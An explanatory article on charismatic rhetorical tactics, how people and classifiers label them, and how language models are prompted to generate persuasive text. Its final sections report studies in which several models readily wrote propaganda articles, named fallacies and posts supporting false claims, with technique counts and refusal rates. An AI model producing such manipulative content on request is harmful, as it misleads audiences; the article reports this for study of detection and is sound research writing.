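# Detecting charismatic persuasion tactics in text written by language models

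## What charismatic tactics are and how they appear in text

Charismatic tactics are ways of speaking that leadership researchers count as signals of charisma, such as metaphor, contrast, moral appeal and setting ambitious goals. Speakers have used them since antiquity, but until recently a person had to compose them. A language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer text it receives, can now write a rousing speech within seconds of being given an instruction, called a prompt. This raises the questions of whether a language model can write rhetoric that sways people and whether another model can detect it.

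Researchers flag charismatic tactics with a classifier, a model that assigns labels to text. Each label records which tactic a sentence contains. Researchers usually build the classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned the general patterns of a language and training it further on examples of the task.

A trained reader can tell from the words alone that a sentence uses a charismatic tactic. The sentence may still have no effect on listeners, or it may persuade them to do something that is good for them. Showing that it persuaded anyone requires data on an audience, and judging the persuasion harmful requires knowing the speaker's purpose and whether the speaker's claims are true.

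### From a gift to a signal

The word charisma comes from the Greek for a gift, and early definitions stayed close to that meaning. Max Weber, the sociologist who brought the term into social science, wrote of leaders with supernatural or at least exceptional powers, which researchers cannot measure. In 1977 the psychologist Robert House tried to describe what such leaders do, but he still applied the term to any leader who had charismatic effects on followers. In 1985 Bernard Bass made charisma part of a wider theory of leadership, and his work led to the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which became the most common instrument. Followers rate their leader on statements such as "Displays a sense of power and confidence", and researchers treat the scores as a measure of charisma.

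Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), in *Charisma*, reviewed 280 articles and concluded that the usual definitions and the usual questionnaire both confuse charisma with its effects. If charisma is defined as the power to have profound effects on followers, researchers can't test whether it affects followers, because the definition assumes that it does. Questionnaire ratings have a related fault. Followers who know that their team has had a good year tend to credit the leader with confidence and vision, whatever the leader did, and the good year may also have made the leader more confident. Either way, ratings would rise with performance even if charisma had contributed nothing. Antonakis and colleagues excluded another 98 quantitative studies from their review for using a measure with this fault to predict other outcomes.

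Borrowing from economics, they instead define charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling", where a signal is something visible that a person does partly to communicate. A leader who signals in this way justifies a mission by appeal to right and wrong, describes it in vivid images and shows passion for it. They deliberately left out the word "influence", so under this definition a person can be charismatic without influencing anyone, for instance because the audience does not share the person's values. This was a change of mind for the lead author, Antonakis. His earlier paper with Fenley and Liechti, *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, defined charisma as a form of symbolic influence and held that only followers' perceptions could validate it.

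Researchers can count charismatic signals in a transcript without asking listeners how they felt. For *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) wrote two motivational speeches with much the same content and had trained assistants code every sentence. The charismatic version contained 44 verbal tactics in 48 sentences, and the standard version contained 16 in 41. Charisma in a text can therefore be measured by the density of these tactics, and an ordinary competent speech already has a fair number of them.

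Other researchers define charisma by how people perceive it. *Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Tskhay and colleagues, who asked people how they would describe a charismatic person and reduced the answers to two factors, influence and affability. Affability includes smiling at people often. This definition may well be closer to what most people mean by charisma, but it doesn't identify features of a sentence that a classifier could detect.

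### The nine verbal tactics

The list of tactics comes from *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, which drew it from earlier research on charismatic speakers. Researchers call them "charismatic leadership tactics", or CLTs. Nine of the twelve are verbal, meaning that a reader can find them in a transcript. *Signaling Charisma* (Bastardoz, 2021) sorts the verbal tactics into those that frame a message and those that give it substance. In the examples below, a mayor argues for a flood barrier. The first example contains none of the tactics.

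| Verbal tactic | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Neutral | The council will vote on the flood barrier on Tuesday. |
| Metaphor or simile | Framing | This barrier is the seat belt our town has been driving without. |
| Story or anecdote | Framing | Last winter a woman on Mill Lane carried her dog up to the attic and waited nine hours for a boat. |
| Rhetorical question | Framing | How many more times do we want to drag our furniture upstairs? |
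| Contrast | Framing | We can pay for the barrier now, or we can pay for the flood later. |
| List or repetition | Framing | The barrier will protect our homes, our shops and our school. |
| Moral conviction | Substance | It is wrong to let the poorest streets take the water for the rest of us. |
| Sentiment of the collective | Substance | I know you are tired of watching the river every time it rains. |
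| Ambitious goals | Substance | By next October every house in this town will stand behind the barrier. |
| Confidence that goals can be met | Substance | I have no doubt that we will finish it on time. |

Researchers explain the framing tactics mostly by their effects on attention and memory. A metaphor replaces an abstract point with a picture, which listeners recall more easily. A story does the same at greater length, and it also offers a character to identify with and a moral to draw. Listeners try to answer a rhetorical question, so they take part in making the argument. A contrast sets what the speaker wants against what the speaker opposes. Lists create an impression of completeness. The original tactic was the three-part list. In *Harnessing Large Language Models*, Saeid, Krügl and colleagues (2024) widened it to "Lists/Repetitions" and trained a classifier on all nine tactics.

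Substance tactics tell the audience what the speaker stands for. A speaker who expresses moral conviction presents the plan as morally right as well as useful. Voicing the sentiment of the collective makes the speaker look like one of the group, or at least like someone who understands it. An ambitious goal gives people a target and, in theory, a higher opinion of what they can do. Expressing confidence that the goal can be reached assures them that their effort will not be wasted. Much of this remains theory. The speeches in *Just Words?* differed in several tactics at once, so Antonakis and colleagues could not tell which of them mattered.

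Framing tactics are often visible in the wording, for example as a question mark or a pair of opposed clauses. Substance tactics depend more on meaning and circumstance. A reader who does not know the size of the town or the state of its finances cannot be sure that finishing by October is ambitious. A sentence can also contain more than one tactic. The mayor's contrast repeats "we can pay", so it could reasonably receive two labels.

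Text leaves out the three delivery tactics, which are gestures, facial expressions and an animated tone of voice. The popular claim that words account for only 7 per cent of communication comes from a misreading of a 1967 study of how people interpret single words spoken with a matching or clashing emotion, according to Tur, Harstad and Antonakis in *Effect of Charismatic Signaling in Social Media Settings*. In the data from *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, speakers who used more verbal tactics also tended to use more nonverbal ones (a correlation of 0.48). A transcript of a human speech therefore carries some indirect information about its delivery. Text from a language model carries no such information, because it has no delivery until a person or a synthetic voice performs it.

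### Rhetoric as a costly signal

The usual explanation for why listeners take a good metaphor as a reason to follow someone comes from the economics of signalling. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability directly but can see a degree, which is informative because people without the ability find it much harder to earn. A signal that everybody finds equally hard or easy does not separate the able from the rest. Tur and colleagues compare a well-made metaphor with a yellow wig. Anyone can put on the wig, but making the metaphor takes some verbal skill and knowledge of the subject and the audience, so the metaphor is evidence of ability.

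Bastardoz thinks this works better for some tactics than for others. The framing tactics are hard to produce and suggest intelligence. The substance tactics suggest intentions, which are easy to fake, since a dishonest speaker can profess moral conviction as fluently as an honest one. In a small group whose members know each other for years, a leader who breaks promises suffers for it later, but modern audiences seldom know a speaker that well and often forget broken promises. Ambitious goals are a partial exception, because naming a target that is demanding but still believable takes knowledge of the field.

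There is little evidence for the link with ability. Bastardoz cites research in which people with higher fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, came up with more creative metaphors. But Schuller and colleagues report that Tskhay and colleagues found no relation between scores on a standard reasoning test and either of their two factors of charisma. Those factors do not count the tactics a person uses, so the result is only indirectly relevant. In their 2016 review, Antonakis and colleagues suspected that mostly able leaders can produce the signal, but their definition of charisma does not assume that the signal is accurate. Speechwriters had also weakened the link long before computers did because, as Tur and colleagues note, the audience credits whoever delivers the speech.

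Language models much further weaken the link between charismatic writing and the writer's own skill. A mayor with no gift for words can ask for twenty metaphors about flood barriers and pick the best, with almost as little effort as a gifted one. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) argues that text in general becomes less reliable evidence of what lies behind it once AI narrows this difference in effort.

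The clearest numbers come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, a large online labour market, to model a market in which workers put effort into written applications and employers infer ability from them. They then simulated the same market with applications that reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Because the simulation assumes an extreme case and job applications differ from speeches, the figures indicate the direction of the problem for charismatic rhetoric but not its size.

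Able people may also respond by trying harder. In the theoretical model of *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), the least able workers buy their whole signal from an AI system once the price is low enough. The most able then have to work harder than before to stand apart, unless the price falls so far that the effort is no longer worthwhile. If the same holds for rhetoric, gifted speakers could have to work harder to distinguish themselves from rivals who buy AI-written text for very little.

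So far, audiences seem slow to discount charismatic language. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, although the use of generative AI is widespread. Discounting may also have only a limited effect. According to Tur and colleagues, the tactics work partly through what listeners infer about the speaker and partly through how they take in and remember the message. When rhetoric takes little effort to produce, listeners lose the grounds for that inference, but the picture of the seat belt is as easy to remember as before.

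### Propaganda techniques and manipulation

Charismatic tactics are one kind of persuasive device. Tur and colleagues distinguish them from obedience to authority, conformity with a group and the compliance techniques that the psychologist Robert Cialdini made famous. In work on text, they are most often confused with propaganda techniques.

Researchers who study propaganda compiled that list, which includes loaded language, appeal to fear and name-calling. Many of its entries are faults by definition, such as the straw man, which misstates an opponent's view, but a metaphor or an ambitious goal is not. The two lists overlap in places. Repetition appears on both, and a contrast can become a false dilemma, in which a speaker offers two options and hides the rest. The mayor's contrast between paying now and paying later would also be a false dilemma if a reservoir upstream would protect the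 town as well as the barrier would.

"Manipulation" is a different kind of term, because people use it to judge an act of influence. Philosophers disagree about its boundaries, but the central cases involve deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Manipulation doesn't require a particular style. For example, "Your account closes at midnight" contains none of the nine tactics, but it is manipulation if it is false and the sender is trying to get the reader's password.

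Antonakis and colleagues left the leader's morality out of their definition because they held that such questions belong to philosophy. Schuller and colleagues also note that charismatic behaviour is not tied to any set of values, and they warn that people can misuse it. The same tactics have served public health. Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Combating COVID-19 with charisma*, used a neural network to score the speeches of US governors, and linked higher scores to more people staying at home. A health official might say, "By June every child in this county will have the vaccine, and I know we can do it." A fraudster might say, "By June every member of this fund will have doubled their money, and I know we can do it." Both statements set an ambitious goal and express confidence in reaching it, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would give them the same labels.

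### Precision, recall and F1

Classifiers make mistakes, and researchers describe them with three measures. Suppose a speech has 100 sentences, 20 of which contain a metaphor. A classifier flags 25 sentences, and 15 of those contain one. It has therefore flagged 10 sentences that don't contain a metaphor and missed 5 sentences that do.

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really contain the tactic, here 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of sentences containing the tactic that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Developers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by making the classifier more cautious or more eager. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

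F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a developer can't get a good score by neglecting either one. A classifier that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall and 20 per cent precision, which gives an F1 of 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

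Accuracy, the share of all sentences that the classifier gets right, can mislead when a tactic is uncommon. The classifier in the example gets 85 of 100 sentences right. One that never flagged anything would get 80 right, but it would be useless because it would find none of the metaphors, a recall of zero. All of these figures also assume that somebody knows which 20 sentences contain a metaphor. In practice, people read and label the sentences, and when two readers disagree, the score depends on whose label the researchers keep.

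## Labelling the tactics by hand

People have to label real speeches by hand before researchers can use them to train and test a classifier. *Deep Learning of Charisma* (Carron, 2020) describes this work as long, costly, hard on the coder and prone to bias.

### From a transcript to a score

Tur and colleagues picked 240 talks at random from TED, an organisation that films talks of about 18 minutes or less and posts them online. Three trained coders worked through the transcripts sentence by sentence, marking each of the nine verbal tactics 1 if the sentence contained it and 0 if it didn't. A talk's score was the total number of 1s, so a metaphor counted as much as an ambitious goal.

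Scores from two studies are comparable only if the coders used the same definitions. Tur and colleagues looked for three-part lists, so their coders would probably give the mayor's contrast between paying now and paying later one point, for the contrast. Saeid and colleagues defined lists more broadly, so it could also count as a list and get two points.

Labelling each sentence separately is convenient but awkward for some tactics. A story usually runs over several sentences, so coders have to decide whether to give each one a 1. Repetition is often visible only across sentences, which is why Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) left it out of their propaganda detector in *When Agents Persuade*.

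One clear advantage of coding from transcripts is that the coder never sees the speaker. Tur and colleagues also had two people rate gestures and facial expressions from silent video, and one rater's scores varied significantly with the speaker's looks and sex. *Automatic Machine Coding of Verbal and Nonverbal Charismatic Signaling*, an analysis of 769 TED talks, likewise found that attractiveness and gender influenced human codings of nonverbal signals but not machine codings.

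### Agreement beyond chance

The three pairs of coders agreed on 82.25, 79.94 and 82.60 per cent of the TED sentences. Like a classifier's accuracy, such percentages look too good when one answer is much more common than the other. Nacey, Krennmayr and colleagues (2019), in *What the MIPVU protocol doesn't tell you (even though it mostly does)*, illustrate this with a monkey that has learned to press the "not metaphor" key for every word. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2010), in *Metaphor in usage*, found that about 13 per cent of the words in their English texts were related to metaphor. The monkey would therefore have agreed with them on about 87 per cent of the words, a higher rate than any pair of TED coders reached.

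Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The monkey scores exactly 0, because all of its agreement comes from the rarity of metaphor.

For the three pairs of TED coders, kappa was 0.57, 0.49 and 0.52. Rearranging the formula for the pair with 82.25 per cent agreement gives the agreement they would have reached by chance:

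p_e = (p_o − κ) ÷ (1 − κ) = (0.8225 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.59

Two people who each marked a random 29 per cent of sentences would agree on about 59 per cent of all sentences, both marking about 8 per cent and both leaving about 50 per cent blank. That leaves 41 percentage points of possible agreement above chance. The coders achieved a little over 23 of those points, or 57 per cent.

Tur and colleagues probably compared one result per sentence. If they had compared all nine entries for every sentence, nearly all of them zeros, chance agreement would have been well above 59 per cent. With one result per sentence, two coders could count as agreeing when one had seen a metaphor and the other a contrast, and agreement on the particular tactic would be lower still.

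Whether a kappa of about 0.5 is good enough depends on the scale. Nacey and colleagues use one in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak".

Short texts are harder to code. Tur and colleagues also had three people, two of them from the TED study, code 2,964 tweets by chief executives and members of the US Congress. The coders agreed on 78 to 80 per cent of the tweets, only slightly less than for the talks, but the kappas fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. One coder found no tactic in 74 per cent of the tweets, and when most answers are zero, more of the agreement is due to chance. Tweets of at most 140 characters also give coders little context.

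### Why whole speeches look more reliable

Tur and colleagues also report standardised alpha, which is higher when coders' scores rise and fall together. It was 0.96 for whole talks and 0.81 for single sentences. With three coders, these values imply that the average correlation between pairs of coders was about 0.89 for talks and 0.59 for sentences.

The gap arises because mistakes in opposite directions cancel when the labels are added up. Suppose one coder finds metaphors in sentences 3, 10 and 21 of a talk, and another finds them in sentences 3, 14 and 30. Both report three metaphors, although they agree on only one. Over a long talk, many such differences cancel.

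Talk length also raises alpha, because longer talks have room for more tactics and so every coder's total goes up, however carelessly the coder reads. Talk length and the study's other control variables together accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the average scores. Alpha also ignores differences in level, so a coder who found exactly twice as many tactics as a colleague in every talk would still look perfectly consistent with that colleague.

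A reliable total for each talk is enough to study whether talks with more tactics attract more views. A classifier that labels sentences requires reliable labels for individual sentences, so the relevant figures for it are 0.81 and the kappas.

### Hard cases

Even well-trained coders would disagree about some sentences. If the mayor says that delays have "undermined" the plan, one coder may label the word a metaphor because it also means to weaken something by digging under it. Another may consider it an ordinary verb because readers no longer picture the digging.

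Questions are difficult to label when they have two purposes. A mayor who asks a public meeting "Who here had water in the house last winter?" may want a show of hands, and may also want everybody to notice how many hands go up. The transcript doesn't show whether anyone answered. Coders from different traditions can also label the same question differently. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a candidate's remark about an opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", as an example of the propaganda technique called doubt. A charisma coder would more likely label it a rhetorical question.

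Moral conviction and the sentiment of the collective often occur together. "We are all ashamed that the poorest streets flood first" expresses both a moral judgement and a feeling that the speaker attributes to the audience. A coder can mark both if the scheme has a separate entry for each tactic, but a coder who moves on after finding one will undercount. If the scheme allows only one label per sentence, two coders who understand the sentence in the same way can still choose different labels.

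### A published procedure for metaphor

For metaphor, linguists have written down how to decide. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, set out the procedure behind the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, a hand-labelled collection that later work has used as training data. As the handbook chapter *VU Amsterdam metaphor corpus* explains, the texts come from news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. The analyst takes each word in turn and follows four steps:

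1. Work out what the word means in this context.
2. Look in a current dictionary for a more basic meaning, which is one that is more concrete, specific and human-oriented.
3. Check that the two meanings are sufficiently distinct. Separately numbered dictionary senses normally count as distinct.
4. Ask whether some similarity connects them. If it does, mark the word as related to metaphor.

"Undermine" passes all four. In the mayor's sentence it means to make less effective, and the dictionary separately lists digging under something. In both cases a thing loses its support. The analyst does not look up which meaning is older, because most speakers don't know. A dead metaphor therefore counts as long as its concrete meaning is still in the dictionary. Comparisons such as similes have their own steps. For doubtful cases, Steen and colleagues follow the rule "When In Doubt, Leave It In" and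 give the words a special code so that other researchers can find them later.

Applying the steps still requires judgement. Nacey and colleagues discuss "melee", for which the dictionary lists two senses, a confused fight and a confused group. A student had marked the word as metaphorical, but Nacey and colleagues consider the senses too close for that, since one is only more specific than the other.

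In an experiment, three experienced metaphor researchers applied the procedure to two newspaper articles of about 1,500 words in total. They disagreed at the preliminary step of deciding what counted as one word, with kappas of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.61 for the three pairs. Most of the disagreement came from misreading the instructions, for instance on whether "straight away" is one unit or two, and better training can fix that.

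Even if coders applied the procedure perfectly, it would not produce the labels that charisma researchers want. On average, one word in seven and a half is metaphor-related, so a fifteen-word sentence contains two, and many of these words are prepositions. In the neutral example "The council will vote on the flood barrier on Tuesday", the second "on" would probably count as metaphor-related because a day is not a surface, but no charisma coder would mark that sentence.

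### Disagreement over propaganda techniques

Propaganda researchers have published more about disagreement between their annotators. Da San Martino and colleagues built the Propaganda Techniques Corpus by having professional annotators mark 18 techniques in 451 news articles. The annotators had to mark the exact stretch of text and name the technique, so the researchers measured agreement with gamma, which accounts for both and tends to give low values. The annotators in each pair first worked independently. Gamma for the two pairs was 0.30 and 0.34 on the stretches alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 with the technique included.

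Each pair then met with a third person, a consolidator, to discuss every instance and settle on a final version. Agreement between individual annotators and that version ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 when measured on both the stretches of text and the techniques assigned to them, and reached 0.76 when measured on the stretches alone. These higher numbers compare each annotator's first attempt with a version the same annotator had helped to settle, so they do not show that the annotators had learned to agree with each other. The whole job took 395 hours, or more than 50 minutes per article.

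The two annotators disagreed mostly because one had overlooked a tactic, and they seldom gave the same passage different labels. Of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had marked, 53 per cent were kept after discussion. When only one person has labelled the test text, a classifier may therefore be right to flag a sentence that person left unlabelled, even though this counts as an error and lowers the classifier's measured precision.

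Annotators often disagree even when they have detailed guidelines. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) report on about 40 annotators who used 60 pages of guidelines to label 23 persuasion techniques in six languages. Agreement was 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, against a recommended minimum of 0.67. When annotators had marked nearly the same stretch of text, they disagreed about loaded language in 4 per cent of cases and about repetition, a label that covered two different things, in 44 per cent. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, also found low agreement on fine-grained labels, and grouped 14 techniques into three broader categories.

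Researchers differ on why agreement is low. Jose and colleagues take the low gamma values as a sign that the task is inherently difficult and subjective. Stefanovitch and Piskorski mostly blame annotators who strayed from the guidelines, such as media analysts who used their own background knowledge or checked whether claims were true. The instances that annotators overlooked in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus also suggest that much of the disagreement is ordinary human error. But training probably couldn't eliminate all of it, since the two curators in the six-language project, who were among its most experienced annotators, had an agreement score of only 0.59.

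Broad judgements are easier to make than labelling specific techniques. In a study by Jose and colleagues, three experts read 200 articles written by the language model Llama 3.1. They agreed well on whether an article was propaganda (an alpha of 0.83) but less well on some of the techniques in it.

### Correcting for coder error

Coding errors also distort what researchers conclude about audiences. If a coder's score is the true number of tactics plus random error, a regression that uses the score to predict views will usually underestimate the link between tactics and views. With no other predictors, a correlation of 0.89 between coders implies an estimate about 11 per cent too small. Averaging the scores of three coders reduces this bias but does not remove it.

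Tur and colleagues instead used the scores of coders B and C as "instruments" for those of coder A. They first predicted A's score for each talk:

score_A = π₀ + π₁ × score_B + π₂ × score_C + control variables + error

They then used this predicted score instead of A's actual one to estimate the relation with views. If A miscounts the tactics in a talk because of a lapse of attention, B's and C's scores can't predict that error, so the predicted score excludes it and keeps only the part that the coders have in common.

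This works only if the coders' errors are unrelated. If coders share a blind spot, perhaps because the same person trained them, the method will treat their shared errors as if they were correct. Tur and colleagues had two instruments, so they could check whether B and C led to compatible results. The results were compatible for views but not for viewers' ratings of a talk as "persuasive", so they switched to a different reference coder and advised caution about the ratings result.

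The correction improves an estimate across many talks, but it can't show which coder was right about a particular sentence. Anyone who wants to train a classifier still has to settle the disputed labels.

### What this means for near-perfect classifiers

Saeid and colleagues report that their classifier reached 98.96 per cent accuracy. If a classifier matched one of the TED coders that closely, and that coder agreed with a colleague on 82.25 per cent of sentences, the same output would match the colleague's labels on at most 83.3 per cent of sentences.

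A classifier may match the final labels more often than individual coders do, because labels that several people have discussed can be better than any one person's. But a score of 99 per cent on ordinary speeches would require labels with almost no mistakes or arguable cases, and no project described here has come close to producing them. If a classifier does score that high, the test sentences were probably easier than real ones, for example because each was written to display a single tactic and left little to disagree about.

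On natural text, classifiers tend to do worse on the techniques that people find hard to label. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that, with a few exceptions, classifiers got their highest F1 scores on the techniques that annotators found easiest. Tur and colleagues used software trained on the TED codings to score their tweets. For each account, the software's scores correlated at 0.59 with the average of the human coders' scores, which correlated at 0.64 with one another.

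## Prompting a language model to write charismatic text

Researchers can avoid much of the hand labelling by prompting a language model to write sentences that use a particular tactic, since each sentence then comes with an intended label. The hard part is writing a precise enough prompt. The model fills in anything left vague with its default patterns, and a classifier trained on the output may learn those patterns along with the tactic.

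### A prompt for ambitious goals

Saeid and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of the nine verbal tactics. They spent about six months trying the prompts on small samples, reading the output and adjusting the wording. Their paper includes the full prompt for ambitious goals, in which they define the tactic, describe the style, give six examples and ask ChatGPT for 1,232 varied, numbered sentences. They don't state which version of ChatGPT they used, so other researchers can't repeat the exercise exactly.

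Under the definition, the tactic sets explicit goals for followers that are ambitious and often specific, unlike vague optimism such as "Better days are coming". Whether a goal is ambitious depends on the circumstances, but here the model invents the speaker, the organisation and the goal together, so there are no real circumstances to judge it by. The model will probably use a large number and a date to make a goal seem ambitious.

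The prompt's style instructions are to write sentences as someone would say them in a speech and to avoid "highfalutin language". The second instruction is sensible because models tend to use long words when they write speeches. The prompt also describes the right tone as that of "a normal presentation". This is riskier because Saeid and colleagues wanted sentences like those in US governors' speeches, and a normal presentation sounds more like a company meeting.

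The six examples make this a few-shot prompt, meaning an instruction that includes examples of the desired output. Examples convey things that are hard to define, such as how long and how concrete a sentence should be. They also narrow the output. Five of the six plainly come from business, such as "By 2005, all TVs we sell in Japan will be LCD model", and the sixth, on cutting carbon emissions, could also come from business.

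The examples also work against the prompt's request for maximum diversity, especially in how sentences open. Five of the six examples open with a date or a period of years, and the sixth has a date as its fourth word. A model that follows them will produce hundreds of sentences beginning "By 2030" or "In five years". It can also make a supposedly new sentence by changing only the year and the number in an example. A classifier trained on such sentences might learn that a date followed by "will" means an ambitious goal. It would then flag "By Tuesday the council will publish the minutes" and miss "No child in this town will ever again go to bed afraid of the river".

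Some examples contain more than one tactic. One sets the goal of leading the market "not just in sales, but in sustainability, inclusivity, and innovation", which is also a contrast and a three-part list. Another uses the metaphor "paving the way". If the model imitates these features too, many of its sentences will contain two or three tactics but be labeled with only one.

The oddest part is the request for 1,232 sentences at once, which would come to about 25,000 words at 20 words each. Saeid and colleagues ran into the limits of the service and had to split their requests into smaller batches. Still, it makes sense to ask for many sentences together, because the model can take into account what it has already written. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one item with requests for 20. Sets from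 the larger requests scored 25 to 28 per cent lower on a measure of repeated phrasing, and classifiers trained on them generally performed better.

Separate batches lose this advantage because the model can't see what it wrote in earlier ones. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested this by asking a model for five exam questions, clearing the conversation and repeating the request 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34 per cent of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The paper's remedy was a program that stores every accepted item, rejects close matches and steers later requests towards topics the model has not yet covered. A researcher collecting ambitious goals could do something similar by hand, asking the model for twenty goals a hospital director might set and then twenty a football coach might set.

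### One tactic or several

Asking a model for one tactic per sentence gives every sentence an obvious label. This works better for rhetorical questions and contrasts than for stories and repetition, which usually need several sentences. Asking for longer passages allows for those tactics, but someone then has to identify which tactics each sentence contains.

Researchers who generate text with propaganda techniques have made the same choice at the level of whole texts. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) took 972 press releases from US agencies, most of them in defence, and had three models attack each release with 23 techniques, one at a time. The models wrote each attack as both a press statement and a social media post. They were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and two small open models from 2024, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

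Models don't always use the technique they are asked for. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and a Claude model, for a named rhetorical fallacy, such as a straw man. GPT-5.5 and Claude refused most of the requests, and when they complied, they produced a different fallacy about half the time. The other two almost never refused, but between a third and a half of their texts contained two or more fallacies. Fallacies are a harder case than metaphors or goals, partly because a model may avoid them on purpose. Even so, somebody has to check whether each sentence uses the technique named in its prompt.

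### Writing freely or rewriting a human text

A researcher can also start from something a person wrote. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, used both methods to build Persuaficial, a benchmark of persuasive texts in six languages. They took passages that human annotators had marked as persuasive in news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They then had four models produce new versions in four ways. The models were GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemma 3 27B, both from 2025, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which first appeared in December 2024.

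| Approach | Starting material | Task for the model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Human passage | Keep the meaning and the level of persuasion | 79 words |
| Intensified rewriting | Human passage | Keep the meaning and strengthen the persuasion | 87 words |
| Subtle rewriting | Human passage | Keep the meaning and make the persuasion less obvious | 81 words |
| Open-ended writing | One-sentence factual summary of the passage | Write a short persuasive text | 65 words |

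When the model rewrites the human passages, which averaged 72 words, the content stays the same, so a researcher who compares the two versions can attribute most of the difference to wording. Open-ended writing gives the model more freedom, but both its arguments and its style may then differ from the human ones.

Suppose the mayor's sentence is "The barrier will protect our homes, our shops and our school." An intensified version might be "Nothing will ever protect our homes, our shops and our school better." A subtle one might be "Towns with barriers tend to have drier winters." The subtle versions were much harder for detectors to recognise. They may still persuade strongly, since a reader who doesn't notice an appeal may not resist it, but only a test on readers could settle whether they do.

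The models mostly followed the prompts. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 97.69 per cent as persuasive and faithful to the instruction. The figure fell to 88.2 per cent when the texts also had to preserve the facts, so rewriting changes the facts more often than it fails to persuade.

Models also tend to change a sentence's meaning when they add a single figure of speech. *MetFuse* (2026) describes a method that turns literal sentences into figurative ones with guidance about their structure. Human annotators judged 84 per cent of a sample of 250 to be metaphors. Prompting without that guidance did worse, and the model often restructured the sentence and lost or altered its meaning.

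A language model can remove tactics that the human author used when it rewrites a text. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays edited by language models contain more emotional and more analytic language than the originals, and they lose the first-person voice. People who relied heavily on a model also used more statistics and expert opinion in their arguments. For example, if a mayor's draft begins "I was standing on Mill Lane when the water came", the model could replace that story with a paragraph on regional flood risk.

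### Which requests models refuse

Jose and colleagues extracted one-sentence theses from 1,000 news articles and asked models to turn each into a one-sided article in the style of propaganda. GPT-4 (2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (both 2024) and o3 (2025) refused. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (both 2024) and Mistral Small 3 (January 2025) complied. Responses differed even among OpenAI's models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3).

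Jose and colleagues then ran the articles through a detector trained on news that people had labelled as propaganda or not. It classified 99 per cent of the GPT-4o and Mistral articles as propaganda and 77 per cent of the Llama articles. The other 23 per cent of Llama's output was articles that the detector classified as not propaganda, rather than refusals. The detector also flagged 24.5 per cent of the articles that Mistral wrote under instructions to be neutral, 14.4 per cent of Llama's and none of GPT-4o's, so Mistral's 99 per cent is a little less impressive than GPT-4o's. A standing instruction to GPT-4o not to produce propaganda made no difference, but fine-tuning Llama did.

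A second detector counted individual techniques in the articles and in propaganda written by people:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | More than humans | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as much | No clear difference | Twice as much |
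| Name-calling | No clear difference | A third as much | About half as much |

The models used more emotive wording and appeals to group loyalty than human propagandists do, and two of them insulted opponents less. The excess comes partly from the prompt, which called for a passionate, urgent tone and bold claims, while the human authors had no such instructions. The detector also tends to count phrases such as "our state" as flag-waving even in harmless sentences, which would inflate the count for any model that often uses "our".

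Newer models refuse some requests and accept very similar ones. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5 refused most requests for a named fallacy. But in a test of political even-handedness in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused only 1 per cent of requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 per cent and Grok 4.3 10 per cent. Refusals were even rarer in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), where models were asked for a post supporting a false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4 per cent of these requests, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6 per cent, and eight other models, including GPT-5.5, refused none.

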